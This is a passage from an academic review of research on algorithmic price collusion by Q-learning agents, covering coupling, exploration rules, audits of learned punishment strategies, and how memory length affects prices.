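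Coupling is possible because Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken. In one of Banchio and Mantegazza's pricing examples, two firms with no costs each charge either 2 or 0.5. The cheaper firm serves the whole market, where demand is 3 minus the lower price. Each firm earns 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low price. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing.

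The run below uses invented starting values, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of zero. The firms have been charging the high price, and a few random price cuts have raised their estimates for the low price. Firm A's estimate for the low price has just passed its estimate for the high price. Neither firm explores during the run.

| Period | A's estimates (high, low) | B's estimates (high, low) | A charges | B charges | Profits (A, B) |
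|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000, 1.010 | 1.000, 0.970 | low | high | 1.25, 0 |
| 2 | 1.000, 1.034 | 0.900, 0.970 | low | low | 0.625, 0.625 |
| 3 | 1.000, 0.993 | 0.900, 0.936 | high | low | 0, 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.900, 0.993 | 0.900, 0.967 | low | low | 0.625, 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.900, 0.956 | 0.900, 0.933 | low | low | 0.625, 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.900, 0.923 | 0.900, 0.902 | low | low | 0.625, 0.625 |
| 7 | 0.900, 0.893 | 0.900, 0.874 | high | high | 1, 1 |

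In period 1, firm B earns nothing at the high price, which lowers its estimate for that price enough to make it switch. Both firms then charge the low price most of the time, and their estimates for it fall towards 0.625. Neither firm is charging the high price, so their estimates for it stay at 0.9, which still mostly reflects what it earned when both firms charged it. In period 7, the high price looks better to both firms, and they return to it together. Random price cuts will then slowly raise the estimates for the low price again, and four would be enough to take firm A's from 0.893 to above 1.

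One firm cuts its price, the other follows, and after a few periods both go back to the high price. Each earns 3.75 over the six periods, compared with 6 if prices had stayed high. Firm B switches only because its own profit has fallen, but an observer who saw only the prices could easily mistake this pattern for a punishment.

To analyse such cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza replace the random learning steps by a smooth average path, which becomes accurate as the steps get very small. For two players who start with the same estimates, they prove that lasting cooperation is possible if the exploration rate is below

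$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

At $g = 1.8$ the limit is two thirds, far above the usual 10% or less in such experiments. Players who reach the cooperative outcome cooperate at least half of the time. Whether they reach it depends on their starting estimates, and some pairs end up defecting.

Coupling can also divide up a market. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers bidding for three search keywords, including one for each advertiser's brand. Bidding on all three is always the most profitable choice for each advertiser individually. More than half of the 50 simulations ended with both doing so, but in 18, each advertiser learned not to bid on the other's brand keyword. This raised their expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

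### Failing to see that undercutting pays

If coupling comes from updating one estimate at a time, updating all of them should end it. Asker and colleagues compared the two methods using their short-sighted algorithms, in a market that Banchio and Mantegazza describe. Two firms have unit costs of 2 and choose from 100 prices up to 10, and the firm with the lower price serves all the buyers. When each algorithm updated only its estimate for the price it had charged, prices ended up above the competitive level. When it updated its estimates for all 100 prices, using what each would have earned against the rival's actual price, prices fell to the competitive level.

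The two-price example shows why. Suppose both firms have estimates of 1.00 for the high price and 0.97 for the low price. While both charge the high price, each can calculate that the low price would have earned 1.25, so its estimate for the low price passes 1 after two periods. Both then switch to the low price. Each can now calculate that the high price would have earned nothing, so each firm's estimate for the high price falls to 0.90, 0.81 and eventually zero. Because the estimate for the low price stays higher, the firms never return to the high price.

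Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this works generally when one action is always best, and in price competition of the kind that Asker and colleagues simulated. However, to work out what it would have earned at other prices, a firm needs to know its rival's price and how buyers respond to prices. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, notes that Asker and colleagues found substantially less collusion even when the algorithms knew only that demand falls as the price rises. But *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* reports that when Decarolis and co-authors simulated an ad auction with several equilibria in 2023, updating everything made bidding less competitive.

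Algorithms that don't explore at random can reach high prices in another way. Hansen, Misra and Pai studied the upper confidence bound algorithm, which adds a bonus to the estimated profit from prices it has rarely tried and then charges the price with the highest total. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) explains why two identical copies can end up with high prices. If the algorithms are deterministic, both try the same price in the same period, so neither ever undercuts alone and observes what that would earn. This outcome is presumably less likely if random changes in demand affect the two firms differently, because they would then start trying different prices in the same period.

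Abada and Lambin obtained high prices by limiting how much the algorithms explore. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report that these algorithms do not reach high prices when they can explore fully, and that they store too little information to make threats. The researchers regard such algorithms as deliberately suboptimal, which would make the high prices a mistake that better software would correct.

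But Conjeaud's results suggest that firms would not choose to correct it. In Conjeaud's model, two firms choose how much their memoryless algorithms explore, and both earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium. This is because a firm can always earn more than the competitive profit by switching exploration off. If the rival's algorithm explores, the firm's algorithm settles on the competitive action and profits whenever the rival's tries a more cooperative one. If neither algorithm explores, both firms still earn more than the competitive profit on average.

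### Why collusion without memory ends

The cycle in the two-price example depends on the firms having similar estimates. Suppose firm B has made no random price cuts, so its estimate for the low price is 0.625 instead of 0.970. When firm A starts undercutting, B keeps charging the high price for five periods and earns nothing, which lowers its estimate for that price from 1 to 0.59. B then switches to the low price and stays there, because the low price never earns less than 0.625. Firm A returns to the high price now and then, earns nothing, and eventually stops charging it too.

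If the firms explore independently, one of them will eventually make several price cuts in a row while the other makes none. The firms are then in what Compte calls a Q-trap, and returning to the high price is much harder than leaving it. Once both firms' estimates for the high price have fallen to zero, they would have to try it together about ten times, with neither trying it alone in between, before their estimates for it exceeded those for the low price.

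*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* studies algorithms that explore with a small, constant probability, both in the prisoner's dilemma and in games where the firm with the lowest price takes the whole market. It proves that as this probability approaches zero, so does the share of time the algorithms spend away from the competitive outcome, whatever their starting estimates. A single experiment can move them out of any collusive state, but it takes at least two simultaneous experiments to move them out of the competitive one.

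The proof must account for price cycles, because a series of price cuts does not always lead straight to the competitive price. A firm's estimates for some low prices may be far too high. When it undercuts to such a price, it earns less than it expected, and both firms may jump back to higher prices. This could in principle repeat forever, but in each cycle a firm charges a low price and then abandons it, which means that its estimate for that price has fallen. If only one firm explores, its rival's inflated estimates fall with each cycle until only the competitive price looks worth charging. With a small enough exploration rate, periods in which only one firm explores will eventually occur.

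The wait can be extremely long, because exploration also creates exaggerated estimates. Suppose a firm earns 1 per period at the high price and has a discount factor of 0.95, so its future is worth 20. It tries another price at random and earns nothing. The update still moves that price's estimate towards $0 + 0.95 \times 20 = 19$, because the formula includes the value of returning to the best price afterwards. In the two-price example, permanent competition is worth only 12.5. If a price war breaks out later, the price that earned nothing will look better than the competitive one, and the firm will have to charge it repeatedly before its estimate falls below the competitive price's.

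*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* therefore models learning as a random walk towards the competitive outcome. Some experiments bring the firms a step closer and others take them a step back. If steps forward are more frequent, the expected time to reach that outcome grows roughly in proportion to the distance, but if steps back are more frequent, it grows exponentially. For example, if the competitive outcome is 50 steps away, and 30% of experiments lead forward and 20% back, the paper's formula gives an average of 480 experiments. With the two percentages swapped, it gives about 19 billion.

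In simulations with 100 prices, steps back were nearly always more frequent when both firms explored at random, and the time to reach the competitive price rose very steeply with the discount factor. If at least one firm avoided experiments with unprofitable prices, the firms reached the competitive price in a reasonable time. Experiments may also be rare. A firm that sets a price every minute and explores once in a million periods makes one experiment about every two years, so it may not exist long enough to make even 480 experiments.

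The simulations also test Banchio and Mantegazza's theory and support it only in part. The theory predicts more cooperation when the algorithms explore less, but reducing exploration from 10% to one in 100,000 lowered cooperation for values of $g$ up to 1.6. Reducing the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005 should have brought the results closer to the theory, which assumes very small steps, but cooperation then survived only when $g$ was about 1.8 or more. On the theory's smooth average path, two players with equal estimates stay equal forever, while in real learning, chance drives their estimates apart. Coupling therefore seems to last best where undercutting gains little, and it is less general than the theory suggests.

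Collusion without memory can last under some exploration rules. The theorem does not cover the softmax rule that Waltman and Kaymak used, under which collusion can be the stable outcome. It also requires exploration to continue. If exploration stops, as it effectively does at the end of most pricing experiments, the firms can stay at a high price, much as in Chica and colleagues' model.

### A rival that makes no threats

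In all of these cases, at least one firm could earn more if it understood the market better. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues look for high prices that persist when neither firm is making a mistake. In their model, buyers purchase one unit in total from the cheaper seller, as long as its price is no higher than 1. Production costs nothing, so competition drives the price close to zero, and a monopolist would charge 1.

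One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which means that any shortfall in its average profit relative to the best single fixed price shrinks to zero over time. This seller can see its rival's prices, so it can work out what every other price would have earned. The other seller draws its price from the same probability distribution in every period. Because it never reacts to what its rival does, it cannot threaten to punish a price cut.

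Suppose the second seller picks prices uniformly between 0 and 1. If the learning algorithm charges $x$, it makes the sale with probability $1-x$ and earns $x(1-x)$ on average. This is highest at $x = 1/2$, so the algorithm learns to charge about 1/2 and earns 1/4. The second seller makes the sale whenever its price falls below 1/2, and earns 1/8. Buyers pay 3/8 on average, although one seller chooses its price at random and the other responds to it as well as possible.

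The second seller can do better with a different distribution. Suppose that it charges more than $x$ with probability $c/x$, for every $x$ between some number $c$ and 1, and charges exactly 1 with the remaining probability $c$. Whatever price the learner charges in this range, it earns $c$ on average. A tiny adjustment to the distribution then makes a price just below 1 its best choice. The second seller undercuts that price most of the time and earns

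$$\int_c^1 x \cdot \frac{c}{x^2}\,dx = c \ln\frac{1}{c},$$

which is highest at $c = 1/e$, or about 0.37. Both sellers then earn about 0.37, and buyers pay 0.74 on average. This calculation treats prices as continuous, but it matches what Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically for grids of up to 200 prices.

Neither seller can gain much by changing its strategy. The learner already responds as well as it can to a rival that never reacts. The second seller could charge lower prices, but the learner would then learn to charge less too. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that the two strategies are approximately an equilibrium if the learner satisfies a stricter condition called no swap regret, which means that the learner could not have earned noticeably more by replacing every use of one price with another. With any no-regret learner, prices stay well above the competitive level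 as long as the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing uniformly at random.

This example shows that high prices can arise without threats or mistakes, although some deterrence is involved. The second seller keeps its prices high because the learner would respond to a lasting reduction. This is not punishment in the usual sense, because the learner would respond only to make more sales and would hardly react to a single low price. But the second seller's pricing still depends on how its rival would respond, which is part of what Harrington means by collusion.

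The result also depends on the two sellers using different kinds of strategy. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if both use common no-regret algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, prices converge to the competitive level. This agrees with what Asker and colleagues found when both algorithms updated every price.

### What memory may still add

Memory could make collusion less vulnerable to differences between the firms. In Conjeaud's simulations of memoryless algorithms, a firm that explored more than its rival learned sooner that defecting is profitable, and it could defect more often while the rival kept cooperating. Both firms therefore have an incentive to explore more, so in equilibrium they explore too much and lose part of their joint profit. An algorithm that remembered its rival's last action could respond directly to a defection, instead of waiting for its own estimates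 to fall.

High prices sustained without memory can also collapse when a new competitor enters. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* describes a study by Lambin in which an established firm has stopped exploring by the time a second firm enters and starts to explore. Prices then converge to the competitive level, because the established firm's estimates for high prices fall and don't recover. An established firm with a working punishment strategy might instead teach the newcomer that undercutting is unprofitable.

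The theorems give some support to the idea that memory makes collusion more stable, since Askenazi-Golan and colleagues show that punishment equilibria can survive continued learning. But their result assumes that the algorithms start close to the equilibrium and that their learning rates decline, while the memoryless algorithms can start anywhere and keep a constant learning rate. Part of the difference in stability could therefore come from these assumptions rather than from memory.

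## The view that the apparent punishment does not deter

Critics of the punishment account accept most of what Calvano and colleagues observed in 2020, including that a forced one-period price cut usually loses money. They dispute that the rival's response keeps prices high by making undercutting unprofitable. Algorithms that cannot punish sometimes settle on high prices too, so algorithms that can punish might reach high prices for the same reasons.

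### Price rises set off price wars too

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that a firm sets off a price war when it raises its price as well as when it cuts it. As part of a larger audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the standard test market, switched learning off, and repeated this test. When they forced one firm up to the monopoly price for one period, its rival lowered its price in 960 pairs, from a starting level of 1.78 to an average of about 1.51. After a forced cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, to about 1.47.

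A firm that raises its price from 1.78 to 1.93 on its own already earns only 0.26 in that period instead of 0.32, while its rival earns 0.40. The rival would do better to keep its price or raise it too than to start a price war.

Calvano and colleagues pointed out in a 2023 reply that grim trigger also punishes price rises, and Epivent and Lambin accept that the behaviour can be part of an equilibrium. According to the 2020 appendix by Calvano and colleagues, the learned punishments are harshest after large price cuts and milder after rises, and the averages in the audit differ in the same way. Punishing rises therefore doesn't rule out deterrence, but it makes it less likely that the algorithms learned their response because it deters undercutting.

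Epivent and Lambin also found that their algorithms sometimes settled on outcomes that were worse for the firms than competition, and then punished departures from them. This finding is harder to fit into the punishment account. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain that it happened when the permitted prices were shifted below the competitive price, and that the algorithms punished moves up towards it. The folk theorem allows even this, because punishments can be harsher than competition. But if price wars follow departures from bad outcomes as well as good ones, they can at most explain why prices stay where they are, not why they became high.

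### Passing the test without an equilibrium

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, constructed a pair of strategies that passes the impulse-response test although the strategies are not in equilibrium. The firms choose between the monopoly price (high) and the competitive price (low), and follow these rules:

| Last period's prices (A, B) | A charges | B charges |
|---|---|---|
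| high, high | high | high |
| high, low | high | high |
| low, high | low | low |
| low, low | high | high |

Suppose a researcher forces firm A to charge the low price once. Firm A earns 0.368 instead of 0.337 in that period. Both firms then charge the low price for one period, earning 0.223 each, and return to the high price. Firm A therefore loses money overall from the cut if the discount factor is above 0.27. But firm A never responds to a cut by firm B. Firm B could charge the low price in every period and earn 9% more, so the two firms' rules are not an equilibrium.

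This shows that a researcher needs to test both firms, but it is less damaging to the 2020 results than it first appears. Firm B's threat is effective, and firm A's rule is a best reply to it in all four states. The pair fails only because firm A makes no threat in return. The algorithms in the 2020 experiments were identical before training, so which one is forced to cut its price should not matter on average. If many pairs were like this one, the unpunished firm would have been forced to cut about half the time, and its cut would have been profitable. Cuts were profitable in only 6 to 8% of sessions, so at most about 16% of the pairs could be of this kind.

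A price cut can also lose money when the rival does not respond. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, trained algorithms that could see their own last price but not their rival's. Across 100 simulations, prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When Courthoud forced one algorithm to cut its price, the rival kept its price unchanged. The first algorithm then lowered its price further and recovered only after several unprofitable periods, which Courthoud calls self-punishment. It would have kept its gain if it had gone back to its old price, so the cut was unprofitable only because of the algorithm's own learned rule.

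Self-punishment explains little of the loss in the 2020 experiments, where the rival did lower its price. In the period after a cut from 1.78, the deviating firm earned 0.253 at its learned price, and no other price would have earned it more than about 0.256. However, a test that returns the firm to its learned rule after one period tries only one of the many ways to exploit a rival's high price.

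Den Boer and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of their two-price market, where every pair of strategies can be checked. About 41% ended with both algorithms playing win-stay, lose-shift and 2% with both playing grim trigger, which are the only equilibria that punish a low price. Another 4% ended in permanent competition, and the remaining 53% or so ended with strategies that were not an equilibrium. Yet both firms charged the high price about three quarters of the time. Punishment in equilibrium therefore accounts for many of the high prices but not all.

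Den Boer and colleagues conclude from this that the algorithms do not systematically learn to collude. But in the same results, more than 40% of pairs learned an effective punishment by trial and error, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the punishments are only apparent. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports a similar result from another market simple enough that the learned strategies can be read, where the most successful algorithms learned win-stay, lose-shift. Q-learners can learn to deter in small games, but the standard test market has a much larger table, which leaves far more room for mistakes.

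### The audit's other tests

Den Boer and colleagues objected that the 2020 article reported average price paths, which could hide quite different patterns in individual sessions. In their audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined their pairs one by one, and their findings support the original result on this point. In 98% of the pairs, both prices returned to their old level or cycle after a forced cut, taking 4.7 periods on average.

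They then argued that this return is little evidence of punishment. Once learning has stopped, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, so prices must eventually settle or repeat in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs (89%), all 225 states eventually lead to the same resting point, so prices return to it after any disturbance, whether a cut, a rise or a change by both firms at once.

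To see how much of this comes from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables of another 1,024 pairs with random numbers.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| States leading to the main resting point | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Forced deviations followed by a return | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average time to return | 5.1 periods | 14.1 periods |

Prices return in 70% of trials even with random tables, which contain no learned punishment, so a return alone is poor evidence that the algorithms have learned to restore cooperation after punishing a rival. Training does make the return faster and more reliable.

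But a single resting point isn't evidence against punishment either. Win-stay, lose-shift also brings two players back to mutual cooperation from every state, and it can be an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues had already found a return from every state in most sessions of their 2020 study, and interpreted it as resumed cooperation. The return fits both interpretations, and so does the overshooting after small price cuts. Whether deviating is profitable depends on the prices during the episode and on what else the firm could have done, and neither can be inferred from the return.

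In another test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each trained agent with a scripted opponent that plays grim trigger. Both started at a cooperative price, which the opponent would keep charging unless undercut. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77%) undercut the opponent within four periods and set off permanent punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent.

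That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show that the agents have no punishment rule. A frozen agent that starts at the constant prices its own pair had settled on would keep repeating its price as long as its opponent did the same. Any agent that undercut from the test's starting prices must therefore have come from a pair that had settled on other prices or whose prices cycled. For such an agent, the starting state was already a deviation. A perfect grim-trigger player that had agreed on 1.78 would also fail this test if it started at 1.93, because it would immediately switch to the competitive price.

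The results against nine scripted opponents, including grim trigger, support the narrower conclusion. The agents' average collusion index fell from 0.67 with their training partners to 0.155 with the scripted opponents. Against an opponent that always charged the monopoly price, the index was only 0.22, which corresponds to the agents charging about 1.57. The most profitable reply to that opponent is about 1.66, so the agents were neither cooperating with it nor exploiting it well.

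In the audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also compared each agent's responses with the price that would earn the most in a single period. They took the states in which the agent had charged its usual price and recorded how its next price depended on the rival's last price. The rank correlation between these responses and the most profitable one-period replies averaged only 0.18, ranging from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents.

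This test can't distinguish punishment from its absence, because a punishment strategy need not follow the one-period best reply. Consider a grim-trigger rule that charges 1.78 if both firms did so and 1.47 otherwise. As the rival's price varies, the rule's price stays the same except at the tenth of the 15 permitted prices, where it is higher. Its correlation with a steadily rising best-reply curve would be about 0.12, lower than the average for the trained agents.

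Finally, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built two punishment rules by hand to check whether a one-period memory was too limited. One charged the competitive price for as long as the rival's last price was below a threshold. The other did the same but never returned to cooperation, using its own last price to record that punishment had begun. Both fit into the same table of 225 states and worked as intended, so a one-period memory is enough to represent an orderly punishment strategy. But the trained tables contain no such clear division between cooperation and punishment, and look mostly like noise away from the resting point.

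### The most profitable deviation

The audit's strongest evidence comes from a calculation of how much each firm could gain against its partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated the original test and found that the one-period price cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%). On average, the firm gained 0.035 at once and lost 0.208 later, after discounting. They then calculated how much the firm could earn if it could also choose its price in every later period.

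With the partner's rule frozen, this is a problem for a single decision-maker. Let $g(s)$ be the price that the partner charges in state $s$. If the firm charges $p$, it earns $\pi(p,g(s))$, and the next state is the pair of prices $(p,g(s))$. The highest discounted profit that the firm can earn from each state satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_p \left[\pi(p,g(s)) + \delta V(p,g(s))\right].$$

A computer can solve this by starting with a guess for all 225 values and applying the formula repeatedly. At $\delta=0.95$, each round reduces the largest remaining error by at least 5%. The calculation considers all 15 prices in every state and, unlike Q-learning, involves no random exploration, so it is certain to find the best plan. The calculation also accounts fully for the partner's retaliation.

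On average, the best plan earned 17.5% more than the firm's learned rule. The median gain was 16.2% and the largest was 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing a best reply, and both agents did so in only one pair.

A firm can gain this much even though a single cut loses money, because the partner's table may contain poor responses in states that it rarely meets. Suppose two firms have settled at 1.78, and the partner answers nearly every other state with 1.55. Suppose also that two entries in its table are badly wrong. If it last charged 1.55 and the firm charged 1.70, it jumps to 1.93. If it last charged 1.93 and the firm charged 1.66, it stays at 1.93. The firm can then follow this plan:

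| Period | Firm's price | Partner's price | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| 3 and after | 1.66 | 1.93 | 0.41 |

Over the first two periods combined, the firm earns less than it would by leaving its price alone. But from the third period on, it undercuts a partner that no longer responds, and its discounted profit comes to about 8.0 instead of 6.4. In the original test, the firm would have gone back to its own rule in period 2 and might never have reached the two faulty entries. The example is invented, but when a single price cut is unprofitable, any plan that the calculation finds must similarly take advantage of what the partner does later.

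Another Q-learner can find such plans without an exact calculation. Courthoud took trained pairs of algorithms and restarted exploration for one while keeping its partner's rule fixed. The retrained algorithm learned a more profitable strategy than its original one. It found no such improvement when its partner always charged the competitive price.

Why didn't the algorithms find these strategies while they were learning together? Courthoud points out that as exploration fades, an algorithm tests its strategy almost exclusively against one-period deviations. If it explores in one period out of fifty, it tries a particular one of the 15 prices at random about once in 750 periods, and a particular sequence of two prices 750 times less often. Q-learning can also piece a plan together from separate experiences, since each update uses the highest estimated value in the next state. But those estimates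 come largely from earlier periods, when the partner was still exploring and behaved differently.

### Why the 2020 losses were so small

The audit's gains seem to contradict the results of Calvano and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that the average loss from not playing best replies was only 0.2%. Part of the difference comes from training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their main population for a fixed two million periods, restarting from random prices every 10,000 periods. When they trained five more pairs without restarts until the strategies were stable, as in the original experiments, the average gain fell to 10.4%, which is still about fifty times the loss Calvano and colleagues reported.

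Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain the rest by the kind of deviation each study considered. They read the 2020 article as measuring how much a firm could gain by changing its price once at the resting point and then returning to its learned rule. It is a standard result for discounted decision problems that if no such one-time change is profitable in any state, longer deviations aren't profitable either. Applying this result requires checking every state, because a profitable deviation can pass through states that don't occur in normal play.

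The numbers are consistent with this explanation. A plan's total gain is the discounted sum of its gains at each step, each measured against returning to the learned rule at that point. Over the equivalent of 20 periods, a total gain of 17.5% requires an average of about 0.9% per step, and a total of 10.4% requires about 0.5%. Calvano and colleagues reported an average loss of 1.8% over all 225 states. If these are losses from a single poor choice, a rival that keeps steering play into such states could accumulate gains as large as those in the audit.

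However, the 2020 documents don't clearly support this reading. The appendix defines the loss as the shortfall from the highest profit that a best response could achieve. If that means the best plan over all future periods, the two studies disagree. But the article describes a system of linear equations, and the equation for the best plan contains a maximum, so it is not linear. It therefore seems more likely that "best response" means the best one-period change. In that case, the "best replies" in half of the 2020 sessions were best only among one-period changes, and Calvano and colleagues were too quick to conclude that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit the algorithms. Running the full calculation on the original trained pairs would settle the matter.

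### Which deviations need to be deterred

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the trained pairs resemble a self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine introduced in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each player's expectations match everything that happens in normal play but may be wrong about what would happen if someone deviated. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, no player could gain by deviating, even if it correctly understood how the others would respond. Two firms can remain in a self-confirming equilibrium indefinitely because neither observes anything that would correct its mistake.

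On this account, prices stay high because neither firm tries the deviations that would be profitable. This describes the end of training well but the beginning less accurately. In the 2020 experiments, the algorithms tried prices other than the ones they eventually settled on, but mostly while their rival was also choosing at random. Their estimates may be wrong because they are out of date rather than because the algorithms have no experience of those states.

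Defenders of the punishment account can reply that a threat needs to stop only the deviations a rival might try. Late in training, these are nearly all one-period changes. A response that makes them unprofitable helps keep prices high, even if a rival could profit from a cleverer plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation may deter simple deviations. The 2023 experiments by Calvano and colleagues also support this reply, since randomly exploring algorithms charged competitive prices when they had no memory or gave little weight to the future. The audit did not vary memory or the weight given to the future.

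The reply is stronger than it may seem, because finding the best plan requires knowing the partner's whole rule. A real competitor would have to learn that rule by experimenting in the market, and each period reveals the response in only one state. At a discount factor of 0.95, profits earned 100 periods from now are worth 0.6% of the same profits today, so a firm could lose more from the experiments than it later gained from the plan.

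Den Boer and colleagues use the same discounting to argue that the firms have little to gain from learning to collude. Profits after the first 165 periods contribute less than 0.1% of the discounted total, while the algorithms need at least 400,000 periods to settle. The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* therefore concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. If the discount factor is taken literally, a firm would not profit from learning in a live market either to collude or to exploit collusion. It would need to train its software beforehand in a simulation, or change prices so often that the discount factor per period was much closer to 1.

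Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as punishment, which further experiments cannot settle. Both sides accept that a one-period price cut usually loses money, that price rises also provoke lower prices, and that prices return from almost any state. Most of the trained pairs meet Harrington's definition of collusion if the punishment only has to make one-period cuts unprofitable, but almost none do if it has to make every possible deviation unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the deterrence incomplete, meaning that it is genuine against a one-period cut but spurious against the most profitable deviation.

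Experiments could show whether longer training would close the gap. The fall from 17.5% to 10.4% suggests that better training removes some of the exploitable mistakes, but the second figure comes from only five pairs. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, ten times as much exploration raised the share of pairs that learned an equilibrium with punishment from 46% to 54%, and a hundred times as much raised it only to 55%. If the same holds in the larger market, some pairs would remain exploitable however long they trained.

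## Whether more memory raises prices

Algorithms that remember prices might charge more than algorithms that don't, even if their learned punishments would not stop a clever rival. Banchio and Mantegazza predicted in 2022 that they would, because memory makes it possible to reward and punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reply that Q-learners with a one-period memory can do this but don't. Their reply concerns strategies rather than prices, and all the agents in their audit had the same memory, so testing the prediction requires experiments in which the memory varies.

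### No memory against one period

In the best-known comparison, by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learners with a one-period memory reached an average profit gain of 85% in the standard test market, while those without memory reached 18.5%. Rounding alone can produce a gain of about 12%, so the memoryless algorithms earned close to competitive profits. But the two runs also differed in ways other than memory, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

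| | No memory | One-period memory |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in the table | 15 | 3,375 |
| Discount factor $\delta$ | 0 | 0.95 |
| Learning rate $\alpha$ | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Speed at which exploration fades, $\beta$ | $10^{-4}$ | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Periods until strategies are stable | 5,000 | over 1.5 million |
| Average profit gain | 18.5% | 85% |

Calvano and colleagues made exploration fade faster without memory because 15 entries take far fewer periods to learn. They meant to keep the expected number of random visits to each cell the same. For $n$ firms and $m$ prices, this number is

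$$\nu = \frac{(m-1)^n}{m^{kn+n+1}\,\bigl(1-e^{-\beta(n+1)}\bigr)},$$

in a version that Kasberger and colleagues corrected. It comes to about 21 with a one-period memory. Without memory, $\beta = 10^{-4}$ gives about 190, while $10^{-3}$ would give about 19. The higher value would also fit the 5,000 periods better, because at $10^{-4}$ the algorithms would still be choosing at random three times out of five by then. The printed value may therefore be a misprint. Either way, the memoryless algorithms had at least about as much experience of each price as the others had of each cell.

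The discount factor is a bigger problem. Calvano and colleagues set it to zero because a memoryless algorithm can't respond to past prices, so the same price is best whatever the discount factor. But the discount factor still affects learning. Memoryless algorithms in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* took far longer to reach the competitive price when it was high. With the usual 0.95, the memoryless algorithms that Calvano and colleagues tested might have earned more than 18.5%.

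Lowering the discount factor without changing memory can also produce a gap this large. At a discount factor of 0.35, algorithms with a one-period memory had a profit gain of 16%, slightly less than those without memory.

Other experiments disagree about whether this first period of memory raises prices. The group's 2023 experiments, in a simpler market, also found competitive prices without memory when the algorithms explored at random. But Waltman and Kaymak's memoryless firms, which used the softmax rule, earned most of the extra profit a monopoly would earn. For algorithms whose random exploration fades, one period of memory probably raises prices, but the 18.5% figure doesn't reliably show how much.

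### Two periods in the test market

Memory of more than one period could raise or lower prices, because it allows longer punishments but makes every strategy harder to learn. In the 2024 version of their study, Kasberger and colleagues add that longer memory allows longer cycles of play, which may contain fewer rounds of cooperation.

In the standard test market, the second period of memory lowered profits and weakened the punishments. Calvano and colleagues report these averages:

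| | One-period memory | Two-period memory |
|---|---|---|
| Profit gain | 85% | 57% |
| Fall in the rival's price after a forced cut | 13% | 3% |
| Sessions in which the cut is unprofitable | 94% | 44% |
| Length of the punishment in periods | 6 | 24 |

If exploration fades at the same speed, the larger table reduces the expected number of random visits per cell from about 20 to about 0.1, so most cells never get one. Calvano and colleagues say that more exploration restores some of the lost profit. In their results for three firms with a one-period memory, where the same problem is smaller, more exploration together with a lower learning rate raised the profit gain from 64% to 75%.

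Insufficient learning is probably not the whole explanation. Four firms with a one-period memory need a table the same size as two firms with a two-period memory. The four firms had a similar profit gain, 56%, but a price cut was unprofitable in 90% of their sessions. The longer memory itself seems to make punishments harder to learn.

Deterrence also fell further than profits. With a two-period memory, the firms still earned more than half of the extra monopoly profit, even though cutting the price for one period would have been profitable in most sessions. Many of those high prices therefore can't have depended on punishment.

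### One, two and three rounds in the prisoner's dilemma

Kasberger and colleagues make a fairer comparison in their prisoner's dilemma. Extending memory from one round to two and then three enlarges the table from 8 cells to 32 and then 128. With each added round, they make exploration fade four times as slowly, which keeps the number of random visits per cell constant. They also keep the learning rate and discount factor the same.

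The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices after training for algorithms that remember one, two or three rounds. The figures for 1,000 visits are calculated from the gaps the study reports between human and algorithmic cooperation.

| Reward $R$ | $\delta$ | 20 visits per cell: 1, 2, 3 rounds | 1,000 visits per cell: 1, 2, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.75 | 31, 23, 22 | 27, 3, 0 |
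| 32 | 0.90 | 9, 11, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 39, 42, 21 | 20, 17, 18 |
| 48 | 0.90 | 66, 59, 52 | 81, 100, 94 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 38, 33, 30 | 8, 8, 19 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 55, 45, 41 | 85, 97, 91 |
| 48 | 0.95 | 60, 49, 46 | 91, 100, 100 |

In the other five treatments, cooperation never exceeded 3%.

With 20 visits per cell, algorithms that remembered three rounds cooperated less in every row than those that remembered one. Averaged over all twelve treatments, cooperation was 3 percentage points lower with two rounds of memory than with one, and 7 points lower with three than with one.

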